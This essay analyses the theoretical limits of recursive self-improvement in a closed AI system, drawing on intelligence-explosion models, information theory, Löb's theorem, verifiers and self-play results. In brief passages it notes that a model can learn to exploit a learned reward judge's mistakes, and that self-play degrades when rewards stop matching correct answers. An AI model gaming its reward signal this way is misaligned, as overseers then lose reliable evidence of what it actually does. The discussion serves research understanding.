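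### Whether software alone could cause an explosion

In 2012, Hutter called an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware implausible, but he gave no calculation. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue instead that AI systems that can do AI research could set off a runaway feedback loop without additional chips.

Much depends on how quickly good ideas become scarce. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* sets out the standard model, in which software efficiency A improves at the rate

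dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1, and lower if researchers duplicate one another's work, while β is higher if each discovery makes the next one harder. When AI does the research on fixed hardware, L grows in proportion to A, so the rate of improvement is proportional to A^(1+λ−β). Each doubling of efficiency then takes less time than the last if λ is greater than β, and more time if λ is smaller.

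A small difference between the exponents λ and β greatly changes how long improvement takes. An improvement of 13 orders of magnitude is about 43 doublings. Suppose the first takes a year. If λ exceeds β by 0.2, each doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the one before, and all 43 take less than eight years. If β exceeds λ by 0.2, each doubling takes 15 per cent longer than the one before, and all 43 take about 2,600 years.

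Eth and Davidson conclude from the record of AI research that the feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. That record is the best evidence against Hutter's view, but it comes from a period when researchers also had more chips and data every year. Better hardware may have made some of the algorithms possible to find or worth finding, so ideas could run out sooner on a machine that never changes.

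The exponents also cannot stay the same forever, because a finite machine has a best program. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models how the feedback weakens as a system approaches such a limit. It uses a ratio R = g/σ, where g is how strongly a gain in capability raises the productivity of later research, and σ is how fast further progress gets harder. Gains amplify one another only while R is above 1. In the paper's reference case, σ = 2/(1 − x), where x is progress on a logarithmic scale from 0 at the start to 1 at the limit. If g stays at 5, R is 2.5 at the start and falls to 1 at x = 0.6. With a limit 13 orders of magnitude away, this amplification would end after about 8 orders of magnitude. Progress would continue, but each gain would contribute less to the next.

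In the same model, gains can grow at most R-fold per development cycle, however much research the system does. The length of the cycle therefore matters as much as the supply of ideas. Training a new model from scratch takes months, which Eth and Davidson treat as a bottleneck, although they see possible ways around it. An AI system can redesign its scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. But *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* predicts that such gains will run out quickly if the model stays the same, much like those of Yampolskiy's compiler.

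Experiments are another point of dispute. A closed system can test algorithms on its own hardware without information from outside, but the tests take computing time from its other work. If it can judge a training method only by a three-month run on the whole machine, it can test four methods a year, however many ideas it has. If a run a thousandth of the size is reliable enough, it can test 4,000. More efficient software also reduces the computing each test needs, unless the system has to test ever larger models. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that improving algorithms often takes experiments that use a lot of computing, and again they find possible workarounds. Experiments already account for much of the computing used in AI development. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more computing to develop than its predecessor once experiments are included, even though its final training run was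 smaller.

The two sides also mean different things by intelligence. Forethought's 13 orders of magnitude measure efficiency, which Hutter is reluctant to count as intelligence. He uses a scale on which a perfect agent has a finite score. Progress towards that maximum can still look explosive on another scale. If a chess program's score I rises from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999, where 1 is perfect play, then 1/(1 − I) rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000. Hutter considers the first scale more natural because the step from 0.99 to 0.999 hardly changes how well the program plays.

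Both sides could therefore be right about the same machine, if its efficiency rose a trillionfold while its decisions became only slightly better. Extra time does improve many programs' decisions, but how much depends on the task. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves. A program that could examine 10^13 times as many positions would see about 8 moves further ahead by exhaustive search, counting each player's moves separately, or about 17 with ideal pruning of bad lines. The extra depth would matter a great deal against a strong opponent, but the same speed-up would make no difference in tic-tac-toe.

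Research differs from both games because a program often cannot check whether it has succeeded. Much of the recent progress in AI comes from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns that performance may level off on tasks without such a check, even with unlimited effective compute.

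## What computation can add to information already held

A better algorithm gets more answers from the same fixed inputs. One theorem limits how much those answers can reveal about the outside world, and another limits how complex anything the system writes can become. An answer within both limits can still be very valuable because finding it took computation. Measuring that computation, or the structure it uncovers, requires other tools.

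### What processing cannot reveal

Suppose a closed system gives even odds that a distant star has exploded, but its records include a telescope reading of the star. If such readings are right nine times in ten, using this one lowers the system's uncertainty from 1 bit to about 0.47 bits. The difference, about 0.53 bits, is the mutual information between the reading and whether the star has exploded.

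Let M be an unknown fact about the outside world, D everything the system holds, and Y anything it computes from D, with or without random digits of its own. The data-processing inequality is

I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; D)

where I stands for mutual information. The proof splits the information that D and Y together carry about M in two ways:

I(M; D, Y) = I(M; D) + I(M; Y | D)

I(M; D, Y) = I(M; Y) + I(M; D | Y)

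The term I(M; Y | D) is the information Y adds about M for an observer who already has D. It is zero because the system made Y from D and from digits unrelated to M. The term I(M; D | Y) cannot be negative because learning something never increases uncertainty on average. So I(M; Y) cannot exceed I(M; D).

If the system has no other information about the star, no program can turn its reading into a verdict that is right 95 per cent of the time, because such a verdict would carry at least 0.71 bits of information about the star, more than the reading does. A single guess may still be right by chance. A system that also knows the star's mass and age may do better, since those facts carry information too. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) therefore applies the limit to observations and background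 knowledge taken together.

### How slowly complexity can grow

Kolmogorov complexity has a similar limit. To print the result of applying a program f to an object x, one can join the shortest program for x to the shortest program for f, so

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

where c covers the instructions that connect the two. A deterministic closed system applies the same update rule at every step, so its state after t steps follows from its starting state and the number t:

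K(state after t steps) ≤ K(starting state) + log₂ t + a small overhead

The starting state includes the system's programs. Writing the number t takes about log₂ t bits, and the overhead covers the update rule and the few bits that mark where t ends.

A kilogram of ordinary matter running at its limit since the Big Bang would have performed about 4 × 10^57 operations. Even if each operation counts as a separate step, log₂ t is only 192 bits, equivalent to 24 characters of text. Specifying one file in a memory of 10^25 bits takes another 84 bits for its position and 84 for its length. Apart from the overhead, any theorem, library or successor program the system wrote in that time could therefore be at most 360 bits more complex than the whole system was at the start.

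If the machine is reversible, running the same argument backward shows that its complexity also cannot fall by more than about log₂ t bits. A noise source removes the upper limit, but only by adding random digits.

### Mahoney's argument against self-improving programs

This slow growth seems to count against recursive self-improvement (RSI). In *Is there a model for RSI?*, Mahoney (2008) listed it among the arguments against, because a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity. Among the arguments for, Mahoney noted that brains can learn roughly 10^9 bits although the genes that build them hold only about 10^7, so people should be able to understand their own code. But most of what a brain learns comes from experience, which a closed system no longer gets.

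The claim that a Turing machine cannot build one more complex than itself is false if taken literally. *Re: Is there a model for RSI?* (McCabe, 2008) quotes a counterexample by Peter de Blanc, in which each machine builds a copy of itself that differs only in having a model number one higher. The copies are all different, but only finitely many machines are as simple as the first or simpler, so at some point a machine must build one more complex than itself. The increase is tiny, because even the billionth model number takes only 30 bits to write.

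Mahoney also produced a formal version, which Yampolskiy summarises. A goal is a function that scores a program's output, and a program has that goal if extra running time never lowers its score and eventually raises it. A recursively self-improving program outputs a better program with the same goal, which outputs a better one still, and so on. The first program and the number n are enough to reproduce the nth program, so the nth can be only about log₂ n bits more complex than the first, or about 20 bits for the millionth. Yampolskiy concludes that very little gain in knowledge would be possible in practice.

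That conclusion does not follow, because Kolmogorov complexity does not measure skill. McCabe gives the example of a billion PCs, which together can do far more than one PC, although their complexity is probably within a few orders of magnitude of one PC's. If the PCs are identical, describing all of them takes about 30 bits more than describing one. Kolmogorov complexity also ignores running time. A system that replaced a simple sorting method with merge sort would sort long lists much faster, but its complexity would barely change because both programs are short.

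*Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* responds to a later version of the argument, which defines intelligence as the ability to make correct predictions. Complexity limits prediction in one respect. For any program p that predicts the next bit of a sequence, a slightly longer program can run p and always print the opposite of its prediction, so p gets every bit wrong. A predictor that can learn every sequence up to a given complexity must therefore be nearly that complex, and a closed system cannot write a predictor much more complex than the system's starting state. But the sequences in this proof are constructed only to make a particular predictor fail, and a system could fail on all of them without doing worse at any practical task.

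Mahoney later agreed that the formal version's definitions also fail to distinguish a program that rewrites itself from an ordinary program that would score higher if it ran for longer (quoted in Denis, 2008, *Re: A model of RSI*). Denis had called self-rewriting "only an illusion" because a computer stores programs and data in the same way. Mahoney still wanted the term "recursive self-improvement" to exclude systems that use outside information not available at the start, which rules out schooling, evolution and machine learning. With that restriction, the benefit of self-improvement comes from computing for longer on fixed inputs.

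### Answers that were already fixed

A number determines its prime factors. The only prime factors of 8,051 are 83 and 97, so anyone who knows the number has no uncertainty about its factors in Shannon's sense. The factors' Kolmogorov complexity given the number is also close to zero, because a short program can find them by trying every possible divisor. By both measures, a system that holds the number already holds the information in its factors.

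Finding the factors can still take a vast amount of work. Multiplying two 300-digit primes by long multiplication takes about 90,000 single-digit multiplications. Recovering them from the product by trying odd divisors in turn takes more than 10^298 divisions, but Lloyd's one-kilogram computer could have performed only about 10^68 operations since the Big Bang. Better methods need far fewer steps, and a large quantum computer could find the factors quickly with Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm. The choice of method therefore changes the amount of work but not the amount of information.

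The data-processing inequality sets no useful limit when a system's data already contain all the information in the answer to a question, because the upper bound is then the complete answer. Examples of such answers are the best move in a chess position and the truth of a provable theorem.

### Logical depth

In 1988 Charles Bennett proposed logical depth as a measure of the computational work stored in an object. An object's logical depth is the number of steps that a program of nearly the shortest possible length takes to produce it. The definition allows slightly longer programs because a few extra bits can save a great deal of time. If the shortest program for an object has 1,000 bits and takes 10^30 steps, but a 1,010-bit program takes a million steps, the object is not deep.

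A million alternating digits are shallow because a short program prints them quickly. A million coin tosses are also shallow because the shortest program contains a copy of them and prints it. A table of perfect moves for every chess position would probably be very deep, because the only known short programs for computing it need an enormous search. Bennett showed that no fast deterministic process can turn a shallow object into a deep one. A closed system can therefore become deeper without becoming noticeably more complex, but only by computing for a long time.

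Depth, however, counts steps whether or not they are useful. A program that scrambled a number a trillion times and printed the result would probably produce a deep but useless object. Depth also does not measure what a particular observer can work out. A well-encrypted file may have a short description made up of the message, the cipher and the key, but an observer with limited time and no key cannot tell the file from random noise.

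### Epiplexity

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure of the structure that an observer with limited computation can learn from data. The name is short for "epistemic complexity". Let X be the data and T the number of steps the observer can afford. Each candidate model is a program P that can, within T steps, give the probability of any possible data set and generate samples. Its total cost in bits is

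|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program. The second is the average number of bits needed to record the data when the program's predictions serve as a code, in which likely outcomes get short labels and unlikely ones long labels. If P* is the program with the lowest total, then

epiplexity: S_T(X) = |P*|

time-bounded entropy: H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

A longer program is worth using only if it shortens the encoded data by more than its own extra length. For a million tosses of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, a program that treats the coin as fair needs a million bits to encode the tosses. A program that includes the bias is a few bits longer but needs only about 469,000 bits for the tosses, so the total is shorter. The epiplexity is the length of this second program, and the remaining 469,000 bits are randomness.

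The table compares four ways of producing a million binary digits. The last uses a pseudorandom generator to stretch a secret, random 256-bit seed into a million digits.

| Source of a million digits | Shannon entropy | Entropy for a time-limited observer |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating 0s and 1s | 0 | about 0 |
| Fair coin | 1,000,000 bits | about 1,000,000 bits |
| Coin with 90 per cent heads | 469,000 bits | about 469,000 bits |
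| Pseudorandom generator | 256 bits | about 1,000,000 bits |

All four have almost no epiplexity, because a short program is the best model of each. In the last row, computation creates apparent randomness. With unlimited time, an observer could try all 2^256 seeds and find the right one. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for a secure generator, an observer limited to polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length) can predict each digit hardly any better than by guessing.

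The paper's theorems establish much less about structure. They assume that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and show that some data have epiplexity that grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the data's size. This lower bound grows very slowly, so the evidence that computation can create rich structure comes from experiments.

### Estimating structure from a loss curve

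Nobody can search all programs for the best model, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and estimate how much each has learned. A network's loss is the average number of bits needed to record the next symbol using the network's predictions, and it falls as the network learns. The simplest estimate of epiplexity is the area between the loss curve and its final level. If the loss falls in a straight line from 5 bits to 3 over a million symbols, it averages 1 bit per symbol above its final level, and the estimate is a million bits. The estimate is small for pure noise, because the loss never falls, and for a trivial pattern, because the loss drops at once.

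This method is not rigorous, because it subtracts one upper bound from another, which need not give an upper bound, and does not guarantee that the implied program runs within the time limit. A stricter method trains a second network, the student, on symbols generated by the first. At each step it counts only the bits needed to specify the next symbol to someone who already has the student's predictions. This takes 2 to 10 times as long and typically gives estimates several times lower, but the two methods usually rank data sets in a similar order. Both are better suited to comparing data than to steering training. According to *Compositional Objectives* (2026), neither naturally gives the low-compute signal for each batch of data that a network would need in order to learn to seek out structure directly.

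### Experiments with cellular automata

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update at once at each step. A cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. These three values have eight possible combinations, and a rule lists the next value for each, so a rule is eight bits long and there are 256 rules. Finzi and colleagues started rows of 64 cells at random and ran each for 48 steps. They trained language models to predict the last row from the first, on 100 million tokens (the symbols a language model reads) for each of three rules.

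Rule 15 flips each bit and moves it one cell along, so 48 steps only shift the pattern. The models learned this quickly, so the data had little epiplexity and little remaining entropy. Rule 30 produces chaos, and the models made no progress, so the data had maximal entropy and no measurable epiplexity. Under rule 54, small patterns travel along the row and collide. The loss fell slowly throughout training, which indicated high epiplexity and moderate entropy. The three programs are almost identical and do the same amount of computation, but only rule 54 produced much that the models could learn.

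An ordinary program could, however, predict the last row perfectly under all three rules, because 48 steps of 64 cells take only 3,072 updates. By the formal definition, an observer with time for these updates would find almost no entropy or epiplexity in the last row given the first. The experiment shows what language models can learn from examples when they have to predict the last row without computing the rows in between.

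A second experiment with rule 54 supports this. Finzi and colleagues compared a model that predicted the final row directly with one that could write out intermediate rows. With little computing, the direct model did better, and its epiplexity rose as it apparently learned more of the travelling patterns and their collisions. Above a certain amount of computing, the step-by-step model suddenly did better, probably because it had learned to apply the rule itself. The estimated epiplexity then dropped sharply, because the rule is much shorter than a description of the patterns.

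A system that generates its own data can often do the same, because it has the program that produced the data. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) warns that the epiplexity of simulated data can collapse once the learner has the simulator's code. Learned patterns remain useful where running the code would take too long. In the Game of Life, a two-dimensional cellular automaton, a five-cell pattern called a glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps. A system that knows this can predict with one division that a glider on an otherwise empty grid will move 250 million cells diagonally in a billion steps.

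### Learning more than the generating program contains

Working backward from a program's results can require methods that the program never used. In another test, Finzi and colleagues ran rule 30 for four steps on rows of 32 cells and hid the first h cells of the starting row from the model. The model's loss settled at h bits, the uncertainty left by the hidden cells. The computing needed to reach that loss grew exponentially with h, as it would if the model were testing all 2^h possible starting rows, and the model's estimated epiplexity also grew. The model therefore learned a search procedure that the generating program lacked, but it did not reduce the h bits of uncertainty.

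The order of the data can affect what a model learns. Finzi and colleagues trained models on records of chess games, with the final position placed either after the moves or before them. Predicting the position from the moves is straightforward, whereas the reverse order requires a model to infer how the position could have arisen. Given enough computing, the reverse order led to higher loss but also higher epiplexity, meaning that the models learned more structure from the data. After further training, both groups of models solved chess puzzles about equally well, but those trained on the reverse order were clearly better at judging which side had the better position. A closed system can reorder its records without any new data, but this may not help with a given task, because high epiplexity does not guarantee that the structure is relevant to it.

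A fixed data set also limits how much structure training can extract. Finzi and colleagues combine their estimate with the usual formula for how loss falls as models and data grow. In the limit of unlimited computing, the epiplexity of a data set of N tokens approaches

S = (β/(1 − β)) × D₀^β × N^(1−β)

where D₀ and β describe how quickly the loss falls with more data. If β is 0.3, ten times as much data yields about five times as much structure, but more computing on the same data eventually yields almost none. This limit assumes that the formula continues to hold and that the training method stays the same. With far more computing, a much shorter program might model the same data, for example by simulating the physics behind them, but Finzi and colleagues expect the cost to be out of reach for any physical observer.

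### A fixed ceiling with room below it

*Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) says that, under one measure of usable information, computation can create information "in violation of" the data-processing inequality. The inequality still holds for mutual information, which assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. The newer measure counts only the information a limited observer can use. For an observer who has an encrypted message and its key, decrypting the message leaves mutual information unchanged but can raise usable information from nothing to the whole message.

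Zenil and colleagues illustrate the difference with a list of n entries, all 0 except for a single 1. The complete list identifies the position of the 1, which is log₂ n bits of information. A learner who has read only b entries has, on average,

log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) × log₂(n − b) bits

For a list of 1,024 entries, this is 2.8 bits after 256 entries, 5.5 after 512, and the full 10 after 1,023, when the learner can infer the last entry. More of the list's information becomes available as the learner reads on, even though the list never changes.

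They generalise this by defining accessible information as the most information about a question that any procedure can extract from the data within a given computing budget. A larger budget can raise this amount or leave it the same, but cannot raise it above the limit set by the data-processing inequality. Two systems with the same data can therefore differ greatly in what they know if one has a better algorithm or has searched for longer. In the factoring example, the limit is the complete answer, and computation can supply nearly all of it. For the star, the limit is 0.53 bits, and one simple calculation reaches it.

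More computation also helps only if it goes into a useful procedure. Zenil and colleagues find no improvement when a model only learns to imitate its own output, whereas AlphaZero learned to play chess at a superhuman level by playing against itself, because the rules determined who won each game.

### What thought alone can and cannot add

By thought alone, a closed system can gain:

- consequences of its axioms and programs, such as proofs, prime factors and better chess moves
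- faster programs, and stored answers that save later work
- patterns in its records that it previously lacked the time or the methods to find
- better predictions about the outside world, up to the limit set by its records

It cannot gain:

- more information about the outside world, on average, than its records already carry
- more than about log₂ t bits of Kolmogorov complexity in t steps, unless it has a noise source
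- a predictor that can learn every sequence much more complex than the system itself

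## How a closed system can tell improvement from mere change

A closed system can very easily propose changes to itself. A noise source can scramble parts of its code, and a language model can write thousands of alternative programs. As Zenil and colleagues point out, validation then becomes the bottleneck. The system needs a verifier, a procedure that checks whether a proposed answer is correct or a proposed change is an improvement.

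Even an accurate verifier accepts mostly bad changes if good ones are rare. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is an improvement, and the verifier correctly judges 99 per cent of both good and bad proposals. Out of 100,000 proposals, it accepts 99 of the 100 improvements but also 999 of the 99,900 others, so only about 9 per cent of the accepted changes help. Also requiring approval from a second, equally accurate verifier that makes independent mistakes would raise this to about 91 per cent, but a copy of the first verifier would not help because it would make the same mistakes.

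### Proof before change

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that changes itself only after proving that the change helps. The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a proof searcher. Its axioms describe its hardware, its starting code, the computing resources each operation uses, any available information about its environment, and a utility function that scores its future. The searcher tests short programs that write proofs, in an order based on Levin search. Once it proves that a rewrite has higher expected utility than leaving the code alone, the machine carries out the rewrite, which can replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

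To justify installing merge sort, for example, the machine must prove that merge sort takes fewer steps than its present routine, and that switching now is worth at least as much as waiting, since further searching might find a better rewrite. Any rewrite that passes this test is the best choice available, relative to the machine's axioms and resources.

This design suits a sealed machine because the machine can start with a complete description of its own hardware and has no outside environment to model. But even with unlimited computing power, it must ignore every improvement that it cannot prove from its axioms. A bounded machine must also ignore improvements whose proofs are too long for its memory or take too long to find.

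### Löb's obstacle

Proof becomes harder when a rewrite changes the part of the machine that reasons. Suppose a machine, M₁, is about to hand over to a successor, M₂, which acts only when it has proved that an action is safe. Both use the same formal system, T. M₁ cannot check all of M₂'s future actions in advance without doing all of M₂'s thinking, so it needs a general proof that whatever T proves about safety is true.

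In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent formal system containing basic arithmetic cannot prove the formula that expresses its own consistency. Martin Löb proved a broader result in 1955. For such a system T, let □A mean "T proves A". Löb's theorem states that if T proves □A → A, then T proves A. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains, a proof system can establish its own reliability about a statement only when it already proves that statement.

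The proof relies on three properties of T:

- If T proves A, then T proves □A.
- T proves that if □(A → B) and □A hold, then □B holds.
- T proves □A → □□A.

It also needs a sentence L that refers to itself, which T proves to be equivalent to □L → A. Gödel's methods supply such a sentence. The argument then has five steps:

1. Assume that T proves □A → A.
2. If T proved L, it would also prove □L → A, which is equivalent to L. It would prove □L as well, and the two together give A. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so T proves □L → □A.
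3. Steps 1 and 2 together show that T proves □L → A.
4. That statement is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
5. T therefore also proves □L, and step 3 then gives A.

If M₁ could prove that every action T proves safe is in fact safe, then by Löb's theorem T would prove that every action is safe, including one that wipes the machine's memory. If T could also prove that wiping the memory is unsafe, T would be inconsistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem when A is the statement 0 = 1.

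M₁ can trust M₂ if M₁ has an extra axiom stating that T's proofs are reliable. But M₂ has only T, without that axiom, so it can trust only a successor with a weaker system. A machine that starts with ten such axioms, each stating that the system below it is reliable, can hand over to a successor only ten times. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that a self-modifying machine cannot even affirm the soundness of the reasoning it uses before the change.

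### Ways around the obstacle

The same paper suggests restricting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite, or letting the successor think but not act. A machine could keep a small proof checker that no rewrite can change, and require the successor to submit a proof to it before every action. The machine then needs no general guarantee about the successor's reasoning, because the checker tests each proof separately. However, the machine can never improve the checker, and every action needs a complete written proof.

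In *Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2026) argues that logicians have overstated the barrier. For each ordinary number n, arithmetic can prove that n does not encode a proof of a contradiction. Artemov gives a procedure that writes these proofs, and arithmetic can prove that the procedure always works. He considers this a proof of consistency in the sense the mathematician David Hilbert intended. Gödel's single formula is stronger because it also covers "non-standard" numbers that encode no real proof.

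Artemov concludes that his result removes a perceived barrier to AI systems that verify themselves. The result supports checking proofs one at a time, but doesn't give M₁ the general guarantee it needs. Arithmetic proves that every statement in the series has a proof. To conclude from this that all the statements are true, it would also have to prove that whatever it proves is true, which Löb's theorem rules out.

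Limiting proof length does not remove the obstacle either, because a version of Löb's theorem applies to searches with a length limit. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives a case where this version is useful. Two copies of a program each cooperate if they find a short enough proof that the other will cooperate. If the length limit is high enough, both find the proof and cooperate.

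A bounded machine can avoid the problem for very small parts by testing every case. A component with 30 bits of memory has about a billion states, so a computer can check them all. Each extra bit doubles the number of states, so this is impossible for anything the size of a mind.

Other proposals change the rules of reasoning. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that the standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when they can express self-referential sentences, and it offers two weaker logics that stay consistent. *Logical Induction* (2016) describes a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes. Its current estimates match, on average, the estimates it expects to make later. If it knows what probabilities it will later assign to a series of statements, it adopts them immediately. According to *A Formal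 Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), this self-trust works only with limited precision. It also allows errors in individual cases, so it is weaker than the guarantee M₁ was looking for.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) take up Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's obstacle does not apply to probabilistic reasoning. They sketch a proof that a type of agent that chooses the action with the highest expected utility will not strictly prefer to modify itself. The proof assumes that only outward behaviour affects the agent's utility, and that the agent's choices in different situations never work against each other. They consider the second assumption too strong, because it comes close to assuming that the agent's decisions are good. The theorem concerns whether an agent keeps its properties, so it does not help the agent find improvements.

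### Tests in place of proofs

According to *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026), practical self-improving systems have replaced proof with tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, is a coding agent that rewrites its own code and keeps an archive of versions, which it evaluates on external benchmarks. But *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues) reports a mismatch between agents' benchmark scores and their potential for self-improvement. Its system estimates this potential from the results of an agent's descendants.

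In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no automatic test can accept every real improvement and nothing else. For any program that reads the current version and a proposed one and always answers yes or no, they construct a proposal that runs the test on itself. The proposal fails at its task if the test accepts it and succeeds if the test rejects it, so the test is wrong either way. Making the test random does not help. If a random test always stopped and was right at least two thirds of the time on every proposal, a program that calculated its most likely answer would be a perfect test, which is impossible. A verifier that requires proofs never accepts a bad change, but it misses infinitely many good ones.

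A time limit on testing restores the guarantee for a limited goal. If every proposal that takes more than T steps fails the test, a proposal that runs the whole test inside itself cannot finish in time. The system can then check a finite list of proposals and find one that scores better on the timed test, if one exists. A bounded system can always set such limits, but a better score on a timed test may not mean better performance over longer periods.

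### Schaul's three conditions

A learning system usually adjusts itself in response to feedback, without proof that each change helps. Schaul argues that an agent in a closed system can master any desired skill if it has suitable feedback, broad enough experience and sufficient resources.

A system needs feedback to direct its changes towards improvement. An outside observer's judgement cannot enter a closed system, so the system needs an internal proxy, such as a reward rule or a critic, that continues to match what the observer wants. Learning can correct behaviour that scores badly on this proxy, but not a proxy that rewards the wrong thing. The system may also have too little time to learn if feedback is too rare, too noisy or too late.

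Schaul uses "coverage" to mean the breadth of an agent's experience. A self-improving agent's behaviour determines what data it learns from, so it has to keep exploring everything the observer cares about. Good feedback does not ensure this. A chess program that always opens with the same move may receive the correct result of every game and still learn nothing about other openings.

The argument for scale, meaning enough memory and computing power, is based on experience: with enough of both, even fairly simple forms of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) have solved problems that once seemed out of reach. Schaul then sets this condition aside, because a shortage of computing power is only temporary if computing power keeps growing exponentially. It cannot keep growing this way in a bounded system, so the physical limits on speed, memory and energy also limit learning.

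In 2024, Schaul judged that no existing method of training language models provided good enough feedback for a closed system. Predicting the next word ties a model firmly to real text, but it matches the model's later uses only loosely and gives no feedback on anything outside that text. Human ratings reflect what people want but come from outside the system. A second model trained to imitate those ratings can operate inside the system, but the first model can learn to exploit the second model's mistakes.

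### Why self-imitation does not improve a model

A language model can produce endless training text for its successor. Zenil and colleagues show that this alone gives the successor no direction for improvement. Let Q be the probabilities the current model assigns to possible texts, and R those of a successor trained on the current model's output. With unlimited samples, the successor's average loss is

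E[−log R(X)] = H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

where X is a text drawn from Q, and H(Q) is the entropy of Q, which the successor cannot change. D(Q‖R) measures the extra bits the successor needs because its probabilities differ from Q. This term is never negative, and it is zero only when R = Q. The successor with the lowest loss is therefore an exact copy of its predecessor.

For example, a model might assign a 90 per cent probability to a coin landing heads when the true figure is 95 per cent. On tosses generated by this model, a copy of it has a loss of 0.469 bits per toss. A successor with the correct figure has a loss of 0.499 bits, so training on the old model's output would move the successor away from the correct figure.

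With a limited number of samples, the successor does change, but by chance. If an outcome has a probability of one in 1,000, a batch of 1,000 samples will miss it entirely about 37 per cent of the time. A successor that simply copies the frequencies in that batch will never produce the outcome again, and neither will later generations. Zenil and colleagues measure diversity as V = 1 − Σqᵢ², where qᵢ is the probability of outcome i. When each generation replaces the last with N new samples, the average diversity changes by

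E[V after] = (1 − 1/N) × V before

With 100 samples per generation, half the diversity is lost on average after 69 generations, and eventually only one outcome remains. This is a simple form of model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on their own output lose variety or accuracy. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, cites a 2024 *Nature* study by Shumailov and colleagues in which models trained this way lost the rare cases and degenerated.

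A system can limit this loss by keeping its original data. If it adds each new batch to its existing data instead of replacing that data, the nth batch removes on average only 1/(Nn²) of the remaining diversity in the same simple model. These losses shrink so quickly that, with 100 samples per batch, they total less than 1 per cent however many batches the system adds.

Another method is to draw a share α of each generation's training data from the original records. Ignoring sampling noise, each generation then multiplies the gap between the model and those records by 1 − α. With a share of 10 per cent, about 12 per cent of the gap is left after 20 generations. Zenil and colleagues show that the gap still closes if the share shrinks towards zero, as long as it does not shrink too fast. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on eventually close the gap, but shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on leave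 half of it.

A closed system can do all of this with its archive, which preserves what the system knew when it was sealed, including any mistakes. To improve further, the system needs some criterion other than resemblance to its earlier self.

### Games, code and proofs

Chen and colleagues find that self-improvement in published work tends to be stronger when the verifier is more reliable. The table lists four kinds of verifier in order of reliability.

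| Verifier | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Formal rules | Proof checker | Whether the statement is the one people meant, or is worth proving |
| Running the program | Software tests | Errors that the tests do not cover |
| Learned judge | Model trained on human ratings | Anything the judge has not learned to recognise |
| Self-assessment | A model's confidence in its own answer | Mistakes the model is sure about |

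The rules of a game are a very reliable verifier. DeepMind's AlphaZero, the 2017 program that learned chess by playing against itself, started with the rules and no human games. Its neural network suggested moves and estimated who would win, and a search explored the most promising continuations before each move. The network was then trained to match the moves the search chose and to predict the game's actual result. The search usually chose better moves than the network first suggested, so the network was learning from better play than its own, unlike in pure self-imitation. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost six.

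Absolute Zero (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies self-play to programming. It starts with a language model already trained on human text and code. The model writes short programs, and a Python interpreter runs them. The model then has to predict a program's output, find an input that gives a known output, or reconstruct the program from examples. It gets no reward for setting a task that it always or never solves. For other tasks, the reward for setting them rises as its success rate falls, which encourages difficult but solvable tasks. This training raised the average score of a coding model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) from 56.6 to 61.6 on coding tests. Its average on mathematics tests rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practised only on programs.

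R-Zero, a successor by Huang and colleagues (2025), has no interpreter to supply correct answers. One copy of a model sets mathematics problems, another tries each problem several times, and the system treats the most common answer as correct. Over three rounds, a 4-billion-parameter model improved from 42.6 to 49.1 on mathematics tests. But as the problems got harder, the share of these majority answers that were right fell from 79 to 63 per cent. Agent0 (2025) adds tools such as a code interpreter and reports an 18 per cent improvement in mathematics for an 8-billion-parameter model.

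All three systems started from models trained on large amounts of human text, so some of the gains may come from better use of knowledge they already had. A closed system can also make such gains, but self-play is not automatically stable. Chen and colleagues cite research in which it collapses by default if the system admits poor data or if its rewards stop matching correct answers. The part that sets the tasks may also settle on a narrow range of problems that earn the reward, leaving the system without enough coverage.

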